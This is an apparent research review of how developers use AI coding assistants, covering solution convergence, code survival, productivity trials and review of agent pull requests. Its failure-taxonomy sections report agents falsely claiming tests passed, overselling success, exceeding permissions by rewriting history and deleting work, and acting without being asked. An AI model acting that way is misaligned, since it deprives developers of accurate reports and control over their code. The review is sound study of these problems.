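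Each pair of tasks had one algorithmic task and one system design task. The algorithmic tasks set limits on how a program's running time or memory could grow with its input, which can rule out the most obvious method. One task, for example, involved finding three values that appear in the same order in two lists. With lists of 1,000 values, testing every possible trio means testing about 166 million of them. A program could instead take each value in turn as the middle one and look for a value that comes before it in both lists and another that comes after it in both, which needs only about a million checks. The design tasks, such as building a calendar application that handles scheduling conflicts, had no such limits.

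### Correctness, length and time spent on ideas

The experiment produced 80 solutions, 40 with Copilot and 40 without. Two raters judged whether the idea behind each solution was right, even if the code didn't run.

| | With Copilot | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct idea | 32 | 18 |
| Partly correct idea | 1 | 11 |
| Incorrect idea | 7 | 11 |
| Code runs without errors | 35 | 19 |
| Average lines of code | 75.2 | 45.6 |
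| Average maintainability score | 76.1 | 86.0 |

If we count partly correct ideas as valid, the numbers of valid solutions are fairly close, at 33 with Copilot and 29 without. The two conditions differed more in how many people got their idea to work. Without Copilot, people often knew what to do but couldn't remember the syntax or the right library function, and seven solutions were only pseudocode or ordinary prose. In everyday work they would have looked up the syntax or function, so the ban on web searches probably widened the gap.

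The assisted programs were longer partly because more people finished them. Only 19 of the unassisted programs ran, but the published averages fit a sample of 33, so they must include broken or unfinished programs. The maintainability score comes from an automatic formula that tends to give lower scores to longer and more complex code. Nobody had to extend the programs later, so the experiment can't show whether the assisted ones would have been harder to maintain.

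People spent 28 minutes on average on their two tasks with Copilot and 35 minutes on the two without it. Saghi and colleagues used the recordings to divide this time into stages, such as reading the problem, generating ideas and writing code. Generating ideas was the only stage in which the conditions differed significantly. People did it less often and for less time with Copilot, and two of the 20 didn't do it at all. Saghi and colleagues report the test results but not the average minutes, so it is unclear how much thinking time people saved or lost.

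Participants also had fewer "aha" moments with Copilot, which isn't surprising, since someone given a solution has less to discover. One participant said that with an AI available, "I could just stop thinking at any moment."

### How much closer the solutions were

To measure convergence, Saghi and colleagues used voyage-code-3, the embedding model that Burtch used to compare methods. They excluded solutions based on incorrect ideas, then calculated the distance between each remaining solution and the others written for the same problem in the same condition. On algorithmic tasks, they estimate that the average distance was 44.9% smaller with Copilot than without it (p = 0.005).

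The estimate comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. The simple averages fell by 36% on one problem and 50% on another. Saghi and colleagues assigned the four algorithmic problems at random without balancing the numbers, and the table below shows why the other two problems allowed no comparison. Its counts follow from the published percentages of unique ideas. For example, if three unique ideas are 75% of the solutions to a problem, there were four solutions.

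| Problem | Solutions with Copilot | Solutions without AI | Average distance with Copilot | Average distance without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 4 | 0.231 | 0.361 |
| A2 | 6 | 8 | 0.112 | 0.223 |
| A3 | 1 | 7 | – | – |
| A4 | 11 | 1 | – | – |

The Copilot figure for A1 is the distance between two programs. Most of the evidence therefore comes from A2, which has 14 programs by 14 people, or fewer if some solutions were incorrect. Problem A4 had 11 solutions with Copilot but only one without, so half of the algorithmic solutions could not contribute to the comparison.

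The p value still makes it unlikely that the result is due to chance in who got Copilot. Saghi and colleagues shuffled the labels "with Copilot" and "without" within each problem 1,000 times, and the shuffles rarely produced a difference as large as the real one. Their alternative analyses pointed the same way, with p values no higher than 0.028. But the test covered only two problems, so it can't show whether the result would hold for others.

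Some of the difference may also reflect how complete the solutions were. Across all the tasks, 11 of the 29 valid solutions without AI were only partly correct, compared with one of the 33 with Copilot. If two people had the same algorithm in mind, their solutions could look less similar if one wrote working Python and the other wrote half a program and described the rest.

Ideally, an embedding would ignore such differences, but embeddings are an imperfect measure of whether programs use similar algorithms. Jangra and Muresan compared another leading code embedding model, CodeXEmbed, with the majority vote of six language models on 700 pairs of programs. Given one pair that used similar algorithms and one that didn't, CodeXEmbed would score the first pair as more similar about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Burtch's test of voyage-code-3 had cleaner results, but it used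 only complete, artificial programs.

On the system design tasks, the average distance was 15% larger with Copilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.324). Solutions were more varied with Copilot on two of the four problems and less varied on the other two. These groups were small too, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

### Counting the ideas

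Two researchers also read the solutions and counted the distinct ideas behind them. Saghi and colleagues report 18 unique ideas in each condition, but the totals for the two task types in their table add up to 20 without AI and 19 with it, and the rows for individual problems add up to 25 and 22. Perhaps they counted an idea only once when it appeared in several tasks, which would explain the lower totals. The overall difference is small on any of these counts. For algorithmic tasks alone, they list nine ideas without AI and six with it, which is not a significant difference either.

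Programmers' solutions can become much more similar even when the number of different algorithms barely changes, if more people choose the same one. Suppose ten people use three algorithms between them. If they split four, three and three, 12 of the 45 pairs of people share an algorithm. If they split eight, one and one, 28 pairs do. Saghi and colleagues think something like this happened, with assisted programmers converging on a few dominant strategies.

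This convergence isn't necessarily bad. The assisted solutions were more often correct, and algorithms often become standard because they work well. Shao and colleagues, whose students reused a lot of AI code, suggest that similar solutions may even be a sign that a model has helped most beginners reach a working baseline.

### Four ways of working with Copilot

Participants differed in how much of the thinking they handed over, and Saghi and colleagues grouped them into four ways of working:

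| Way of working | What Copilot did | People | "Aha" moments | Unique ideas per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementer | Turned the person's idea into code | 8 | 49 | 0.72 |
| Verifier | Tested and debugged the person's code | 4 | At least 16 | Not reported |
| Brainstormer | Supplied the idea and the code, which the person then tested | 3 | 4 | 0.42 |
| Copilot | Helped at every stage | 5 | 7 | 0.66 |

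Saghi and colleagues conclude that the implementers and verifiers, who came up with their own ideas, had more insights and produced diverse solutions. The difference in insights is large, at about six per person for implementers and fewer than two for the last two groups. The evidence on diversity is much weaker. Implementers had the highest share of unique ideas, but people who used Copilot throughout were close behind. Saghi and colleagues don't report a figure for verifiers or the embedding distances for each group, which would show more directly whether the people who delegated most were the ones who converged.

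Participants chose how to work, and their choice could depend on the task. Someone who finds a problem hard may hand it to the AI, and a hard problem with a strict time limit may have only one or two good solutions anyway. Saghi and colleagues therefore present the benefit of coming up with the ideas oneself as a hypothesis.

Copilot may have encouraged people to hand over more of the work than they intended. Some participants complained that it returned a complete solution when they had asked only for ideas or pseudocode, and several found it harder to reshape a nearly finished program than to accept it. Still, of the 16 people who had Copilot write most of the code, 11 read through it to check its quality and whether it followed the approach they had in mind.

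### The algorithms that models prefer

When many people leave the choice of algorithm to the same model, their solutions will converge only if the model tends to produce the same algorithm each time. Jangra and Muresan got a narrow range of solutions from each model in their DivAlgo benchmark, which suggests that models do tend to repeat the same algorithms.

DivAlgo also gives some idea of which algorithms the models use most. For each contest problem, Jangra and Muresan picked two human solutions with different algorithms, then checked how many other solutions resembled each one. The more popular an approach was among humans, the more often the models used it, with an average correlation of 0.695. None of the 24 models came from OpenAI, so this is indirect evidence about GPT-4.1, which the laboratory experiment used, but it is consistent with that experiment's results. A programmer who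 asks a model for a solution will probably get the approach that is already most common.

Using different models helps somewhat. These scores estimate the number of distinct algorithms in sets of solutions, with the number of solutions matched to the human ones:

| Source of the solutions | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| One model, same request each time | 4.3 |
| All 24 models pooled, same request | 6.7 |
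| One model, asked for a fundamentally different approach each time | 8.8 |
| Three models pooled, each asked for different approaches | 9.5 |

Changing the request therefore had a larger effect than adding 23 models. Everyone in the experiment used the same model, and some participants gave it the whole problem statement, so their conditions were close to those in the first row.

How a model is asked for variety also matters. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models change a small program 300 times in a row, showing them only the latest version each time. In 87% of these runs, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional method that replaced random parts of the program didn't get stuck this way. Jangra and Muresan had more success by showing the model its earlier solutions and telling it to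 avoid them. Gurkan and colleagues used a toy language for moving an agent around a grid, so their percentages may not apply to ordinary code.

Even a programmer who asks for an unusual method may not get it. When Jangra and Muresan told models to use the approach the models seldom used, the share of solutions that used it rose only from 15.4% to 34.7%. When they asked for the usual approach, 93.8% of solutions used it.

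Some evidence points the other way. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, found that small changes in a prompt can push a model towards a different algorithm. When the task was to visit every item in a tree-shaped data structure, 89% of solutions used recursion, where a function calls itself, if the prompt emphasized readability, and none did if it emphasized saving memory. Irrelevant details such as team names and colour themes sometimes changed the algorithm too, by 26 percentage points on average, though they had no effect in at least half of the cases. Naming the algorithm was the most reliable way to control the choice.

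Real projects differ in their instructions, existing code and libraries, so a single model could give different developers different algorithms. In the experiment, everyone had a short problem and an empty chat, which removed most of that variety. Participants may therefore have converged more than they would at work. But context can also narrow the choice. On one of Narula and colleagues' tasks, the model used the same method in 68% to 84% of cases when the prompt included an irrelevant label, and in only 35% without one.

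Variety is useful in systems that need to keep working when a program fails. Engineers can run several separately written versions and compare their answers, but this only helps if the versions fail on different inputs. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) reports that combining AI-written programs can make a system more reliable, with gains that depend on the task, the programming language and how the programs were generated. Failures still overlapped, so a team can't assume that AI-written versions fail independently.

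### Why the laboratory and Kaggle results differ

Both studies used voyage-code-3, but their distances aren't on the same scale. Raw embeddings tend to share a common direction, which makes all programs look somewhat similar. Burtch subtracted the average embedding to remove this, and also deleted comments. Saghi and colleagues describe neither step. A distance of 0.3 between laboratory programs therefore doesn't mean they were more alike than Kaggle programs with a distance of 0.5. If Copilot wrote comments in a consistent style, the comments could also have brought the assisted solutions closer together.

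Another difference is that everyone in the assisted condition had AI, while an unknown share of Kaggle contestants used it. If half of them did, only a quarter of all pairs would consist of two AI users. If AI cut the distance between methods in those pairs by 45% and left the other pairs unchanged, the overall average distance would fall by about 11%. Burtch's average distances can't rule out a fall of that size, but the effective rank results are firmer evidence that methods stayed varied, so the presence of non-users probably isn't the whole explanation.

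Task size is a more plausible explanation. A short algorithmic problem may have only two or three sensible solutions, and once a person accepts the AI's algorithm there is little left to decide. A Kaggle entry involves many choices about how to clean the data, which features to use, which models to train and how to combine them. Contestants can take the AI's suggestion for one step and still differ in their overall method.

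Results from the laboratory's design tasks support this explanation. The same people did these tasks with the same assistant, the same suggested time and no greater reward for originality, but their solutions didn't reliably converge. Differences in time or incentives therefore can't easily explain why convergence appeared only on the algorithmic tasks, but a difference in the number of reasonable approaches can. This argument would be stronger if the study had compared more design solutions.

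Time and incentives could still partly explain why the laboratory results differ from those on Kaggle. Kaggle contestants usually have weeks or months to try alternatives, and the leaderboard shows them whether a new idea improves their score. In the laboratory, participants had around 15 minutes per task and nothing obvious to gain from an unusual algorithm when a standard one worked.

Burtch's explanation, that people's choices converge when they leave them to a model, also fits the laboratory result, though imperfectly. By Saghi and colleagues' classification, 12 of the 20 participants were implementers or verifiers, who came up with their own ideas. If most people kept control of the method, delegation shouldn't have made their solutions so much more alike. The few people who happened to solve A1 and A2 with Copilot may have delegated more than the rest, or Copilot's suggestions may have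 changed ideas that participants still considered their own. A larger experiment could distinguish these possibilities by having some people commit to an algorithm before they open the chat. If delegation is the cause, their solutions should stay varied.

People may also delegate more as models become more capable. Burtch notes that users may let a model choose the approach when they think its choice will be better than their own.

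## How much of a coding agent's work developers keep

Researchers also study logs of everyday work, because experiments with set tasks can't show how much developers delegate in their own projects. The oldest measure in these logs is the acceptance rate, the share of suggested completions that a developer accepts. At the company ZoomInfo, more than 400 developers accepted 33% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025). If both figures cover the same suggestions, the accepted ones were on average about half as long as the rejected ones.

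*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions from a large technology company. Developers and projects that had accepted more suggestions in the previous week were more likely to accept the next one. The suggestion's length and its similarity to the surrounding code made no meaningful difference. A model based mainly on this acceptance history predicted the decision before the suggestion appeared, with 92% accuracy on a balanced set of accepted and rejected suggestions. Developers may accept out of habit, or the tool may suit some people's work better. The logs don't record what the developer was trying to write, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

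Acceptance also doesn't show what stays in the code, because a suggestion that the developer deletes a minute later still counts as accepted. To find out what developers keep, researchers have to track the accepted lines until the code is committed.

### Following each line to the commit

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a coding agent's work developers kept on real projects. They released the dataset in April 2026 and updated it in September, when it held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public code repositories. The developers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves the conversation with the agent and links it to the resulting commit. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

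For each session, the researchers replayed the agent's edits in order, marked every line as already present or written by the agent, and compared the result with the committed files. They used this comparison to calculate coding efficiency, which is the share of all the lines the agent wrote that ended up in the commit. They also calculated the survival rate, which is the same share but leaves out lines that the agent itself replaced.

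Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, including eight that it replaces after the user complains. When it finishes, 92 of its lines remain. The user deletes 30 of them, overwrites three by hand and commits the other 59. Coding efficiency is 59/100, or 59%, and the survival rate is 59/92, or about 64%.

These numbers are close to the real averages, 59.4% and 65.4%. The table also separates collaborative sessions, in which the human and the agent each wrote some of the committed code, from vibe coding, in which the agent wrote at least 99% of it.

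| Of every 100 lines the agent wrote | All | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the commit | 59.4 | 55.9 | 65.0 |
| Replaced by the agent | 8.1 | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Overwritten by the human | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Deleted by the human | 29.8 | 31.7 | 26.7 |
| Survival rate | 65.4% | 62.6% | 69.9% |

The figures for human overwriting are 100% minus the other three categories. They may be slightly off, since the breakdown implies an overall survival rate of 64.6% instead of the published 65.4%. But they are so small that it is fairly safe to conclude that people mostly keep or delete an agent's lines and seldom edit them by hand.

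Some code counted as deleted could have been edited, for example if someone moved a function to another file and rewrote it there. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand. In 92 cases the code didn't reappear in any form, in four it reappeared with few changes, and in four the committed code was only somewhat similar. Even if all eight were edits, people would have edited only about five of every 100 lines themselves.

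Users also changed code by asking the agent to do it. The agent usually replaced its own lines after the user objected to something, so the 8.1 lines in that row are often adaptation too. Some deleted lines may have come from temporary scripts or from an approach the user tried and abandoned, so deletion doesn't necessarily mean the code was bad.

### What the sample leaves out

The developers in SWE-chat chose to install a new tool and publish their sessions, so they are probably keener on agents than most developers. The data include no private company code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The line counts cover only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could clearly match to commits.

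Abandoned work more directly makes agents look more efficient than they are, because a session doesn't enter the dataset if the developer throws away everything the agent did and never commits. Nobody knows how common this is. If agents wrote 20 lines in abandoned sessions for every 100 in the recorded ones, the true coding efficiency would be 59.4/120, or about 50%.

Coding efficiency rose from 44.3% in the April release to 59.4%. Better agents could explain much of the rise, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The growth of vibe coding can't account for the whole rise. Efficiency in vibe-coding sessions is only about nine points higher than in collaborative ones, so even a complete switch to vibe coding would have added less than the 15 points observed.

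### Developers who said they read every line

In a trial from early 2025, METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, had 16 experienced open-source developers work on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. For the tasks that allowed it, most developers used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

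The acceptance rate of under 44% mentioned earlier comes from this trial and excludes three people who used their own Cursor subscriptions. All the developers said they needed to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three quarters said they read every line of it.

METR's 44% isn't comparable to the similar efficiency figure in SWE-chat's first release, because METR counted generations and SWE-chat counted lines in the final commit. A generation can be two lines long or 200, and a developer who accepted one could still rewrite most of it.

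The difference in editing is harder to dismiss. All of METR's developers said they modified AI code, while people in SWE-chat overwrote fewer than three lines in 100. The type of work probably explains part of this difference. METR's projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict rules about style and documentation, and the developers complained that the AI didn't account for these unwritten conventions. METR's developers also used weaker models. And a developer can truthfully report modifying AI code after changing only a few lines or telling the AI to make the changes.

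The claims about reading every line also deserve some caution. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task. That may be enough for a small change. But the same developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down, so their impressions of their own work weren't always accurate.

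METR's later research has measured speed, not how much code people keep. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

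METR considers these numbers very weak evidence because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. The true speedup is therefore probably larger than the estimates. Similar choices may have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

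METR (2026) later analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimated that the agent made their tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, but treated this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone the same task, making a model-training script run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The study compared two models, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

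The difficulty of finding people willing to work without AI also affects research on reliance, which needs such a group as a baseline.

### The growth of vibe coding

In SWE-chat, how much of the committed code agents wrote varied widely between sessions. Agents wrote at least 99% of it in 41.1% of sessions, humans wrote all of it in 25.0%, and the remaining 33.9% were collaborative. In the sessions where humans wrote all the code, they used the agent for other jobs, such as explaining code, finding bugs or handling commits.

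Vibe coding's share of sessions, measured over 14-day periods, rose from 18.3% in February 2026 to 52.6% in early September, according to the SWE-chat project's website (2026). Some of the increase may reflect who joined the dataset, because hundreds of new repositories entered it during those months.

Developers often intervened even when they left the writing to an agent. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the agent's response, by correcting the agent's work, rejecting it or reporting that something didn't work. They interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, for a total of about half. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Pushback was about as common in vibe coding as in other sessions.

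Some users stepped in before the agent had written any code. Claude Code's step of presenting a finished plan made up about 0.1% of the agents' actions but came right before 14.7% of interruptions. Rejecting a plan takes much less effort than deleting the code that follows from it, and it is not counted in the survival rate.

Users pushed back in half of all turns, but not all pushback reflects a failure by the agent, because it includes people changing their minds. A prompt such as "actually, let's do X instead" counts even if the agent did exactly what the user had asked. The labels are also approximate. A language model assigned them, and it agreed with human judges on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases.

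### What users correct

A stricter analysis found fewer problems and described them in more detail. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. About 5,800 came from SWE-chat's first release, and the rest came from SpecStory, another tool that saves conversations with agents. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which the developer's words showed that something had gone wrong. A second check discarded almost half of these for lack of evidence. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

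The 16,118 episodes fell into seven main types. An episode could belong to more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The examples are based on cases the researchers describe.

| What went wrong | Example | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | It turned a minimal database change into a full migration | 38.3% |
| It misunderstood the request | The user wanted numbered pages and got endless scrolling | 27.0% |
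| It misreported its own work | It said the tests had passed when they hadn't | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | A change broke a feature that had worked | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the problem | It blamed stored data for an error in one file | 11.6% |
| It did more than the user asked | It treated a question as permission to edit | 10.2% |
| It made an error in running a command | It used the wrong file path | 2.9% |

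Faulty code accounts for fewer than a fifth of the episodes. Users more often objected because the agent had done something other than what they wanted. They can often see this without reading any code, as with an unwanted scrolling page or a button that still doesn't work. This fits the SWE-chat finding that vibe coders push back as much as everyone else.

The totals also show the difference between pushback and failure. In sessions run from the command line, most of which came from SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues found about five episodes per 100 user turns, while SWE-chat's first release had reported pushback in 41% of turns. The two figures are compatible because one episode can include several complaints, and a simple change of mind wouldn't normally count as an episode. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how often an agent clearly failed the user in a way the user noticed.

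In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. In 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. In most of these, agents exceeded their permissions, for example by rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work.

Tang and colleagues also report that when the conversation showed how an episode was resolved, the agent had fixed the problem only after pushback in 91.5% of cases. They take this as a sign that safety depends on developers watching closely. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data included only episodes in which the user complained, so mistakes that agents noticed and fixed before the user objected weren't counted. The conversation also showed the resolution in only 9.3% of episodes.

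False reports are perhaps the most worrying category for oversight, because someone who doesn't read the code must either trust the agent's statement that the work is finished or try the program. How often they occur depends heavily on the definition. There are about 18 episodes in this category per 100 sessions, but an analysis by the AI research organization Transluce, cited by Baumann and colleagues, found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

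Between February 2025 and April 2026, users pointed out agents' faults less often per turn. Faulty code made up a shrinking share of these complaints, while broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share. Agents may have improved faster at programming than at following instructions. The data include only faults that users noticed and mentioned, however, so the share of faulty code could also have fallen because developers stopped reading the code.

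### Better code or less scrutiny

The same ambiguity affects the survival rate. Vibe coders kept 65.0% of the agent's lines, and people in collaborative sessions kept 55.9%. Vibe coders may have got better code because they gave agents the jobs that agents do well, or they may have looked less closely and so found less to remove. A small part of the gap also follows from the definition, since a person who rewrites enough lines by hand turns a vibe-coding session into a collaborative one. This part is small because human overwriting accounts for only about one of the nine percentage points.

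Vibe coders typed more per committed line than other users did, and their AI use typically cost $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 in collaborative sessions. This suggests that they don't accept whatever they get, since someone who accepted the first answer every time would have spent very little. But people can have long conversations about how a program behaves without inspecting its code.

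Security flaws are a better test of whether developers inspect the code, because they rarely show when the program runs. Baumann and colleagues used Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns linked to known weaknesses, to scan the files in each commit before and after the change. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative commits and 0.12 for human-only ones.

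Several things could exaggerate the gap of nearly four to one. People chose when to vibe code, and they may have done so more often for new web applications, which offer more opportunities for such flaws than documentation changes do. Two kinds of warning also made up almost half of the total. A third of all warnings concerned automated build settings that fetch an outside tool by a label its owner can later attach to different code, which is a real risk but not a mistake in the program itself. Another 13% concerned JavaScript code that builds file paths from unchecked input, a problem much like the path check in Perry and colleagues' experiment.

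The overall rate of 0.13 per 1,000 lines raises a further doubt because it is barely above the human-only rate of 0.12. If the overall rate pools all the added lines, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of them, although 41% of sessions were vibe-coded. Human-only commits must then have been far larger. If they included copied libraries or data files, which can add thousands of lines without triggering any warnings, the rate for code that people typed could be much higher than 0.12. A comparison of similar tasks that excluded copied and automatically generated files would be more convincing.

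Flaws that get through can also lead agents to write more of them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Vechev (2026) reports that agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the project they were adding to already contained insecure examples rather than secure ones. In web applications, insecure examples reduced the share of correct and secure solutions by only 3.4% on average. In 20 pairs of tasks from C and C++ projects, where the agents had to write code critical to memory safety, the average gap was 35.4%. Telling the agents to be careful about security reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

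In 69.9% of cases, the agents recognized the vulnerability they had introduced when asked to explain their choices. A developer who asks an agent to check its own code before the commit might catch many of these vulnerabilities without reading every line. But the developer has to think to ask, and few participants in the security experiments did.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed work records from 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. After companies adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Developers may have been passing on code they hadn't checked thoroughly, leaving colleagues to find the problems, or reviewers may have been more careful with code they suspected an agent had written.

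## Pull requests written by agents and merged without changes

Code that a developer keeps from an agent session usually goes into a pull request before it enters the shared code. The developer or the agent commits the change to a separate branch and opens the request with a description. Automated checks build the program and run its tests. Other people can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve the request, and the author can respond by adding commits. Someone with permission then merges the branch or closes the request without merging it.

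Merging is often the last chance for a second person to catch a fault before other people's work depends on the code. However, some projects let authors merge their own requests, so a second person may not check the code.

### Claude Code requests and their human counterparts

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code to 157 open-source projects during the tool's first nine weeks. They found these requests by searching GitHub for descriptions containing "Generated with Claude Code". For comparison, they sampled an equal number of requests that the same people had made to the same projects without Claude Code, going back as far as April 2024. Matching by author matters because regular contributors can usually get changes merged more easily than strangers can.

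| | Claude Code | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Single commit, as a share of merged requests | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Single commit and merged, as a share of all requests | 46.0% | 53.3% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |

Watanabe and colleagues treat a merge with a single commit as a merge without revision. By that measure, 54.9% of merged Claude Code pull requests went in unrevised, slightly less than the share for human code. The published counts imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 10 points lower for Claude Code to about 3 points higher. If reviewers were much more lenient with agent code, its rate should have been clearly higher than the human rate.

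Reviewers who treat agent and human requests alike could still be relying too much on the agent if its code is worse. Suppose one in 20 human requests contains a fault and one in ten agent requests does. Reviewers who catch the same share of faults in both will miss twice as many from the agent for the same number of requests. The agent's 54.9% looks ordinary next to the human merge rate, but only data on faults can show whether reviewers relied on the agent too much.

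### What the commit count hides

Developers may have changed an agent's code even when the pull request has only one commit. They can edit the code, or ask the agent to, before they commit anything. The developers in SWE-chat deleted many of the agent's lines at that stage, and a pull request would not show those deletions. Developers can also respond to a reviewer by replacing the original commit with a corrected one, which leaves a single commit on the branch.

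Later commits to a pull request don't prove that a human reviewed it either. Claude co-authored at least one later commit in 41.1% of the pull requests that had any, and a developer may add commits because the work isn't finished.

Watanabe and colleagues read the later commits and found bug fixes in 102 requests, about a fifth of all the merged Claude Code requests. In one case, the agent had treated failed file operations as warnings, and the fix made them fatal errors so that the program wouldn't continue with possibly corrupted data. They didn't classify the revisions to human requests in the same way, so it is unclear whether the agent's code needed more bug fixes than people's code did.

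### Fixes after the merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for faults that people or agents repaired after merging. They took merged requests to popular projects from late 2024 to July 2025 in AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. For each one, they searched the next 30 days for a bug-fix request that changed at least one of the same files. They then used a language model, which they had checked against human judgements, to classify whether the later request repaired the earlier change.

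Over the same period, 3.68% of merged agent pull requests and 2.34% of merged human ones needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). So reviewers seem to let slightly more faults through in agent code, although the comparison doesn't adjust for the size or type of change.

When a merged pull request written by an agent needed a later fix, the same agent submitted that fix 69.6% of the time. Some teams may choose to merge quickly and have the agent repair problems afterwards, which would raise the number of later fixes even if the original code was no worse. The count of fixes also leaves out any fault that nobody noticed within a month.

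Agent pull requests merged after a single commit don't appear more likely to be fixed later. Within a project, merged agent pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix, perhaps because larger and harder changes take more commits.

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automatic code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents wrote, taken from the AIDev dataset. Most of the new problems it flagged made the code harder to maintain, while bugs were less common but often severe. They conclude that a merge is not reliable evidence of good code.

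### Success without visible help

A commit count can't show whether a person contributed to a change, so Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 717 pull requests written by agents from AIDev by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). Of the 364 that were merged, 7.7% had reviewer feedback that the agent acted on, and another 7.7% had commits from a reviewer. In 79.1% there was no sign of either, and the remaining 5.5% were unclear.

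These averages combine agents with very different results. Reviewers gave feedback on or added commits to 29 of 49 merged requests from GitHub Copilot's agent and 25 of 107 from Devin, but only 2 of 208 from Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex combined.

One possible reason is whose account opens the request. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, notes that Copilot and Devin open requests from their own bot accounts, while requests from Codex, Claude Code and usually Cursor appear under the developer's account. A developer can correct the code before opening the request, and the review won't show those corrections. When a bot opens the request, more of the correction has to happen in public. Peralta and colleagues suggest another reason, that the projects using Copilot and Devin had stricter review practices.

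"Human-reviewed" is a misleading label for Peralta and colleagues' sample, because the 79.1% includes both requests that somebody read and approved without comment and requests that nobody read. They use the label because they removed requests without human comments, but their filter removed none of the 2,834 merged Codex requests or the 1,813 from Devin that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues count in the same dataset. It probably removed only requests that had comments from bots but none from people.

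### Why rejection says little about the code

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Of the 353 rejected requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 35.7% had clearly failed, for example because tests failed or a reviewer said the change didn't work. Another 31.2% ended for reasons such as duplication, inactivity or replacement by a newer request. There was no visible reason for the other 33.1%.

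Watanabe and colleagues found even fewer explanations. Of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests, 59 gave no reason for the rejection and only four had a clear technical problem. Five existed only to run the automated checks, so nobody had meant to merge them.

Who submits a pull request can also affect whether it is merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a case in the open-source project crewAI in which the same code deletion was merged under a human author but stalled at approval under a bot account. A rejection rate therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers caught bad code, since it may include good code they turned away.

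### Who did the reviewing

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in AIDev, whether or not they were merged. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had been reviewed only by AI agents, and 15.9% had visible human participation.

Much of this reflects the projects rather than the agents. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, Duma and colleagues found that people took part in 30.1% of the agent requests and 30.8% of the human ones. But about 26% of human comments on agent requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on human requests. People may still have read the code carefully before giving these instructions.

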